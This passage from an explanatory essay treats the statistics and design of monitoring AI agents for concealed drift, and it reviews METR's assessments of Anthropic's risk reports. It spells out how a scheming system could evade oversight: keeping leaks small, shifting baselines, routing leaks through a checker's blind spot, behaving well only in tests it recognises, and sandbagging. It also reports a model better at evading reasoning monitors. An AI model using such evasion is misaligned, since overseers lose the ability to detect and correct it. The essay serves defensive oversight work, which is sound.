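The problem is harder when the operator runs many copies of an agent and must also decide which copies to check. *Distributing inspections in space and time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2013) studies a similar problem with several identical plants, but offers only a conjecture for the general case, based on solved special cases.

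The main drawback of random checking is the labour it takes. At 800 messages a week, reviewers who check a fifth of the assistant's working days would read about 8,300 messages a year, ten times as many as the checker flags. Checking 2 percent of days would cut this to about 830, but reviewers would then catch the assistant on its fiftieth leak on average, instead of its fifth.

### A stated limit on what goes unnoticed

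The second assumption is that a change will be large or lasting enough for the monitor to detect. A strategic system could keep its departures small, so the operator should instead state in advance how much harm the monitor would probably miss and decide whether the company could tolerate it. For the office assistant, the square-root bound gives the flagged part of that harm, about 31 extra messages. The unflagged part depends on what share of leaks the checker flags.

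Staff can estimate that share by planting test leaks. If the checker flagged all 100 planted leaks of one type, it could still be missing about 3 percent of that type, because a checker with that miss rate would flag all 100 about 5 percent of the time. The test would provide no evidence about other types. If the checker flagged 90 percent of leaks in attachments and 10 percent of leaks in message bodies, the operator should use the lower figure, since a strategic system could choose to leak through message bodies. The stated limit would then be about 310 leaks, compared with 34 using the higher figure.

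A company that finds such a figure intolerable has to restrict what the assistant can do, which makes it less useful. Any unnoticed harm from a single irreversible act may be too much, and in that case the operator needs a way to block the act. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about reversible threats, irreversible threats and "diffuse sandbagging", which is deliberately poor work spread over many tasks. It also distinguishes measures that block actions from monitoring that reviews them later.

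### A baseline the system cannot move

The third assumption is that the baseline is sound. A strategic system could shift a moving baseline little by little, or misbehave from its first day, making the misbehaviour part of the baseline. Freezing the baseline prevents the first problem but not the second. To deal with both, the operator needs a standard that the system did not produce, such as the work of employees who did the same job before it.

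A fixed baseline goes out of date, and the monitor then raises alarms about harmless changes, as happened in the simulation by Helm and colleagues. If a harmless change in the assistant's work moved the readings by half a standard deviation, a standard CUSUM would raise an alarm about every 38 readings instead of every 465, according to JMP's figures.

The operator will therefore have to update the baseline sometimes. Before each update, someone should find out why the behaviour changed, using evidence other than the system's own account. The operator should also compare each new baseline with both the previous one and the original. Twelve monthly updates of 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction would move the baseline by 3.6 standard deviations, even though each update might look harmless.

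### Signals that fail for different reasons

No single measurement is sure to track the harm that matters once a system has a reason to make the two diverge. Using several monitors helps only to the extent that they have different weaknesses. Suppose two monitors each miss 30 percent of leaks. If their misses are independent, both will miss 9 percent of leaks. But if neither can detect a certain fifth of all leaks, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest, each still misses 30 percent overall, while together they miss about 21 percent. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 20 percent. A system that knew about the blind spot could make every leak fall within it.

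Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile signals out of training and use them as an independent check. The signals a developer does train against should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones held out. Otherwise, one round of training could spoil both, the way Google's training accident spoiled written reasoning as a signal.

If a held-out probe reveals deception, developers can't simply train the model until the probe stops detecting it. They must find the cause and correct it some other way, then use the probe to check whether the correction worked. Developers also don't know enough about which signals fail together, and Taylor lists this among the questions safety researchers should study.

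### Evidence that checked and unchecked behaviour match

The fifth assumption is that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Operators need evidence of this instead of assuming it, but the evidence is difficult to collect because a session is no longer unchecked once someone inspects it. They can avoid this problem by sampling sessions from complete records after the work is over, because the system has no sign at the time that anyone will read a particular session. They can then compare the rate of misbehaviour in those sessions with the rate in tests.

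Such comparisons need a lot of data. Reviewers would need about 2,300 sessions of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 1 percent rate from a 2 percent rate, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If the rates were 1 and 2 in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 sessions of each kind.

Without such a comparison, a good test result becomes weaker evidence as a system gets better at recognising tests. In the worst case, it behaves well in every test it recognises, and its rate of misbehaviour elsewhere is:

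rate in tests / (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a system misbehaves in 1 percent of tests overall but never in tests it recognises, its misbehaviour rate in the unrecognised tests is 2 percent if it recognises half of all tests and 10 percent if it recognises nine-tenths. This calculation probably overstates the problem for present models, since recognising a test does not always change what a model does.

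OpenAI's latest models show why the formula matters. The company reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores as a loss of ground, because tests are likely to become more misleading over time.

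METR (2026), an outside reviewer, raised the same concern about Anthropic's tests in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, given that the model might have recognised it as a test.

### How METR judged a claim of low risk

Anthropic argued in its August report that misalignment in the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. If a model has unknown misalignment in all settings, Anthropic considers the safeguards only "somewhat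 likely" to work. It also acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert abilities, or be more aware of evaluation, than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

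They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Reassuring results from such methods are only weak evidence of safety, by the same reasoning as in the Bayes calculation for a quiet monitor.

In Balesni and colleagues' terms for safety cases, METR mostly accepted that the models were unable to do serious harm, but not that controls would stop them. Inability is a reasonable basis for calling the risk low, because a system that can't cause a catastrophe can't cause one by hiding its drift. However, Jurkovic and colleagues called the review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

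An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities fails once the model gains the capabilities it lacked. METR relied in part on such an argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a different danger, that models might automate research and development. With much greater access to Anthropic's data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

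Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers state which properties their safety claims depend on and forecast how long those properties will last, so that the claims do not "silently expire". For a claim based on limited capability, the developer would name the test result that would invalidate it. The developer would need other evidence ready by then, because the monitors might raise no more alarms than before.

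### What a quiet monitor can support

A monitor may be quiet because it isn't working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage that it had not noticed earlier. The gap concerned chemical and biological misuse, but a drift monitor could fail in the same way. If the office assistant's monitor stopped working for 48 weeks, its silence would raise little suspicion, because a working monitor that averages 100 weeks between false alarms would stay quiet that long about 62 percent of the time.

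Staff can check for such failures by regularly sending the monitor a planted case that should trigger it. If they test weekly, they would discover an outage within about a week. They would also need a list of every agent in use, since testing a monitor can't reveal an agent that has no monitor. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reports an instance at Anthropic of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

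Once the operator knows that the monitor works, what its silence supports depends on the claim:

| Claim about the office assistant | Support from silence | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No large accidental rise in flagged messages | Strong | Regular tests that the monitor works |
| Total leaks below a stated limit | Moderate | The lowest share of leaks the checker flags, for any type |
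| No hidden goal | Very little | Random checks, ability tests or a search of outside records |

Silence can be strong evidence when it doesn't depend on the party under suspicion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, and thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

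METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own evaluations and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. The second reason also relies on an absence of reports, but it is stronger because many people outside Anthropic were using the model, and anyone who had automated a field with it would have had reason to say so. To prevent such reports, the model would have had to hide its ability from all of these users, whereas an assistant that controls its own flagged messages only has to evade one monitor.

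### The cost of planning for the worst case

These precautions may seem excessive for systems that have not shown sustained concealed drift. UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage in its simulated safety research, and accidental drift is common, so fixing forgotten instructions and faulty updates might be a better use of time than looking for deliberate concealment.

A monitor sensitive enough to catch a careful opponent could also give its reviewers too many false alarms to handle. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a leak, and the monitor catches 80 percent of leaks but wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless messages. It would raise about 250 false alarms for every leak it caught. Reviewers might soon dismiss alarms without looking, as staff did at the Thorp nuclear plant. A monitor designed for the worst case could then perform worse than an ordinary one, even at catching accidental drift.

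This is a good argument against trying to catch a strategic system by lowering an ordinary monitor's threshold. It is much weaker against random checks, because the operator sets the number of checks in advance and no threshold triggers them. Reviewers may still mistake a harmless message for a leak, but they won't face a growing queue of alarms.

The operator can also run both designs at once. An ordinary monitor with a moderate threshold would look for accidental drift and support claims only about that. Random checks and held-out signals would support claims about concealed drift, as far as their measured detection rates allowed. Neither could replace the other. For example, the whole-period test from nuclear accounting has the best guarantee against a deliberate thief, but it would be far too slow for an operator who needs to know this week whether an update has broken the assistant.

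Running both monitors raises the chance of a false alarm. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of one in a given period, the chance of at least one would be almost 10 percent, and keeping the total at 5 percent would require making each monitor less sensitive. A manager might also combine the results into a single statement that monitoring found no problems. Readers could then take months without an alarm from the ordinary monitor as evidence against scheming, when only a handful of random checks had tested for it.

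How much to spend on the second design depends mainly on what the system could do if it were scheming. A company whose assistant handles only routine drafts might reasonably check 2 percent of the assistant's days and accept that it would miss most single leaks. That rate would help little with an agent that could copy the weights of a dangerous model, because reviewers would have a 2 percent chance of catching a single theft, and only after it had happened.
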